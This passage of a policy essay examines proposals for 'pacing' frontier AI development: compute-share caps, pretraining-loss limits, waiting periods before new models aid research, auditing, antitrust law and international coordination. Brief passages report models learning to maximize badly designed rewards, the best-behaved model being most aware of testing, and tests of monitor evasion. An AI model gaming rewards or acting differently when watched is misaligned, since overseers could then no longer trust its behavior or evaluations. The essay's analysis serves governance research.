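All three laws rely heavily on companies' own frameworks, which rarely state how much risk is too much. When Stelling and colleagues graded 12 of these frameworks, every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. A regulator who wanted to add up the permitted risks would therefore have very few figures to use.

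Risk thresholds would set numerical limits on the risk an AI system may add. Koessler and colleagues describe a rule that a system must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to choose such limits, but that risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They also warn that if each company counted its rivals' expected models as part of the existing risk, all of them might behave recklessly because they expected the others to.

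A threshold of this kind would still apply to one system at a time, so, like the casualty limit for each satellite, it would not limit the total risk from many systems. Covering several dangers with one threshold would not necessarily solve this problem. For rocket launches, US regulators replaced separate limits on debris, toxic gas and blast with one combined limit of 1 in 10,000. That limit applies to each launch, so a company that launches twice as often may still create twice the risk.

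## Could AI developers be held to a common cap?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act do not limit how fast the AI industry as a whole develops its models. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for "pacing" this work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems reach a given level of capability. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the research that produces better models. Progress could then speed up until people lose control of it, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

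In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how it would work. By the end of the month there were three fairly specific proposals. One would limit computing power, another would limit a model's ability to predict text, and the third would limit the use of new models in research.

### A limit on computing power for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the fraction of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. This includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms and generating training data. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 66% of its computing power this way, 19% to serve customers and 8% for misuse filters and other kinds of research. If it cut the 66% to 20%, it could raise the share for customers to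 51% and the share for filters and other research to 22%. The limit would probably cost the company less than a complete pause because it could keep all its chips running.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think that a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to set up something more durable.

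A limit on a company's total research computing is different from a limit on the size of each training run. A limit on each run looks much weaker since Anthropic disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, notes that laws in California and New York use this figure as their threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, because algorithms have improved quickly.

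Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would help for a while, but better algorithms would gradually make the new threshold less effective too. Dean and Larsen's limit should stay effective longer because it also covers the experiments that produce those algorithms.

### Who gets to use the chips?

Suppose one developer has a million chips and a rival has 200,000. Under a 15% limit, the larger one can use 150,000 for capabilities work and the smaller one 30,000. If both devoted the same share of their chips to this work before, the limit preserves the larger developer's five-to-one lead, much as free pollution allowances based on past emissions favor established polluters.

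A percentage limit also lets the total number of chips used for capabilities work rise whenever anyone buys more chips or a new company opens, so it is not a true cap. If the industry devotes 66% of its chips to capabilities work, a 15% limit cuts that work by more than three-quarters at first. But if the industry doubles its chips every year, capabilities work will return to its earlier level in a little over two years (66 ÷ 15 = 4.4, or just over two doublings). A company could also raise its own allowance by expanding, though it would have to add almost seven chips for each extra one it used for capabilities work. That is expensive, but less so for a company with plenty of customers for the other six.

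A regulator could instead fix the total at 180,000 research chips and give each developer 90,000, down from 132,000 for the smaller developer and 660,000 for the larger. Equal shares would be fairer to newcomers, but two evenly matched companies might race harder than a leader and a distant follower, and a company would gain by splitting itself in two because each half would get its own share.

An auction would give the chips to whichever developer expected to earn the most from them. The highest bidder might not be the safest, because a company that spends less on safeguards has more left to bid.

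Tradable permits have a similar problem. When a power station sells a carbon allowance, the climate is no worse off. If the smaller AI developer sold its 30,000 permits to the larger one, total research computing would stay at 180,000 chips, but the larger developer would have 20% more and would probably reach dangerous capabilities sooner. But the sale might also remove a competitor, which could make the larger developer less hurried. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The main pacing proposals of late 2026 do not seem to include trading, which is probably wise.

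### A limit on how well a model predicts text

Companies train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts after the first stage. For each piece of text, the loss is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next)

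A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct piece a 25% chance would have an average loss of 1.39, while one that always gave it a 50% chance would have an average loss of 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's losses on November 22 and argued that developers should use the measure for shared safety standards. Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until safety research reached a particular milestone, such as finding a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

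The measure has three advantages. It summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, companies can calculate it before reinforcement learning begins, and it does not reach a maximum as easily as a test that models learn to pass.

There may not be much time to agree on a limit. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68–0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's best released model scores 0.761, and an unreleased one from November scores 0.732. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four months.

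The limit would also have to mean the same thing at every company. Developers divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, a company that divides the passage into 100 tokens reports an average loss per token of 1.0, while one that divides it into 140 reports 0.71. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive common limit would stop Anthropic first.

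Developers could fix this problem by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Somebody would then have to keep that text out of everyone's training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but notes that differences in training methods and data also make companies hard to compare. For now, Mowshowitz mainly wants each company to publish how its own models have changed over time.

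### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it ignores reinforcement learning. The table shows the loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests, as reported by 凤凰网.

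| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

The second drawback is that a company could easily make its loss look worse than it should. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so the company would give up almost nothing. To look weak on capability tests, by contrast, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

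Finally, a limit on pretraining alone could push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. If a company designs a reward badly, intensive training can teach the model to maximize the reward instead of doing what people want. Anthropic scored four recent models for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with its developers' intentions. The smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest scored 2.67, where lower is better.

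Kaplan's first objection is decisive against using loss alone, especially since the evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. The third is much weaker. It rests partly on four models from one company, and Kaplan admits that the best-behaved one was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. Models with stronger pretraining can also do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models should improve too.

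The two companies disagree less than this suggests, because Pachocki already wanted to combine loss with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Together, these measurements would describe the danger better than any single number but would be harder to turn into a limit.

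### A wait before new models help build newer ones

On November 30, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that six weeks is a lot when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

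Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. If people will lose control of AI after six more generations of models, six such waits would delay that by 84 days, and Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. Häggström acknowledges that the calculation's assumption is optimistic.

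A waiting period affects companies differently from a percentage limit. Suppose one company produces a new generation every 90 days and another every 180. If a 60-day wait delayed each generation by the full 60 days, the faster company would slow down by 40% and the slower one by 25%. The rule would therefore narrow the leader's speed advantage, and it would not depend on how many chips either company owned.

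Lifland and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine or more months earlier. In December 2026, for example, a company would be limited to models from early March or before. This might be the easiest proposal to explain, but someone would still need to know what each model is doing.

### What auditors would have to check

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would log every job on its chips and classify it as capabilities work or something else. It would convert different kinds of chips into a common unit and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the totals. The company would also describe a random sample, perhaps 30 at a time, of the projects it had not counted as capabilities work.

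Classifying the work is the difficult part, because teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful to customers. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities toward the 15%, even if it also improves safety. That would stop companies from avoiding the limit by labelling capabilities work as safety research, but it would also make some safety research compete with product development for the same 15%. Lifland and colleagues would instead reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety research and require companies to publish nearly all the resulting code and findings, so a company that used the reserved share to get ahead would be giving its discoveries to its rivals.

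Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could get around their basic method. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, the developer with a million chips could have 60,000 more chips on capabilities work than it reported, which is twice the smaller developer's entire allowance.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all other limits on AI research would need similar audits. A company could obey a waiting period on the computers that auditors can see and break it on others. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that rules for developing frontier AI can be independently audited. Such audits seem achievable for large, well-known data centers, but they would be more like checking a company's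 accounts than reading a chimney monitor, because much would depend on how people classify things.

### Would an agreement be legal?

If the leading developers agreed on a limit among themselves, they could break competition law. American courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to restrict output, whatever its purpose. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The EU's main competition rule expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development".

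There are good reasons to restrict agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that promised to slow their research could be protecting the public, but could also be protecting themselves from competition.

A company is generally free to slow down on its own. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each company could adopt individually, which should be legally safer than a contract. However, a promise to stop only if rivals stop too begins to look like an agreement. A shared safety standard, such as a test that every model must pass, would be easier to defend than a shared limit on research, because courts are more willing to weigh a standard's benefits.

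*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In October the White House and some leading AI companies released a voluntary joint commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path toward self-regulation. But informal support may not be enough, because in 1940 the US Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had quietly approved of it. The simplest solution is a law that imposes the limit, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. An exemption like the one in Friedman's liability plan could also work if it covered limits on research as well as safety talks.

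### Developers outside the agreement

A voluntary limit does not bind a company that refuses to join. If four of the five companies in the running example cut their capabilities research and the fifth did not, the fifth could overtake them and attract researchers who did not want to work under the limit. This is the same problem as leakage under a pollution cap. The same risk would make a company hesitate to adopt a 15% limit alone, since a year's delay is longer than the few months that usually separate the American leaders.

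An American law could cover American companies, but not Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues argue that the law would slow China down anyway. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, so the law would leave them with weaker models to learn from and less to steal. That is plausible while they are behind, but the effect would shrink as they caught up, which is when the United States would worry most.

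josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, explains why a one-sided slowdown is unlikely to work and surveys ways for the two countries to check on each other. Amodei also wants international coordination, but would keep American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House has taken toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though that is a long way from a shared limit.

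Any such limit would raise the same problem of division that arises between the two developers with different numbers of chips. The export restrictions leave China with fewer advanced chips, so a limit of 15% for both countries would preserve the American lead, and China would have little reason to accept it. The United States would have little reason to accept equal numbers of research chips, because that would eliminate its lead.

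### Who should choose the number?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares to the public. Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf answers that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties.

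This criticism seems right about who should have the final say, because every limit favors somebody. A percentage favors companies with many chips, and a limit on loss per token favors companies that use fewer tokens. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to oppose a crude limit on loss, although that does not make Kaplan's arguments wrong. Companies still have to supply most of the information, because nobody else knows how their models perform before release. Amodei wants Congress to make the rules binding, so the dispute is partly about how much a company should do before Congress acts.

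Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. The case for stopping alone is weaker if rivals' models can replace the company's, and stronger if the models are more dangerous together. The same is true of the case for Anthropic's old promise to pause.

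### A limit on research or a limit on risk

A pollution cap limits the cause of the damage directly, so a power station that emits one tonne less sulfur dioxide does less harm. The pacing proposals would limit research computing, loss or the use of new models because people believe that these drive risk, but the connection could be weak. A company could stay under the 15% limit and still discover an algorithm that makes its models far more dangerous. It could also exceed the limit by doing work that makes its models both safer and more capable.

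Slower progress reduces risk only if somebody uses the time well. Suppose the next generation of models carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a limit delays those models by a year. If researchers use the year to improve safeguards, they might bring the chance down to 3%. If they learn nothing useful, the public faces the same 5% a year later. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, partly because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to show what goes wrong.

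Lifland and colleagues describe their first three options, including limits on computing power and on the use of new models, as imperfect proxies for risk. In the long term, they would prefer to limit risk itself, with independent assessors judging each company. A company could then earn permission to go faster by making its models safer, and several companies might agree to use a safer but less efficient method because it would lower all their risk scores. However, the assessments would be subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

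The example they give is a rule that companies must run less than a 1% existential risk per month. If that applied to each company separately, and five companies each ran an independent risk of 1% every month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be:

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

To keep the five developers' combined risk to 1% a month, the government would have to limit each to about 0.2%. Assessors would then have to distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 0.4% risk of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.
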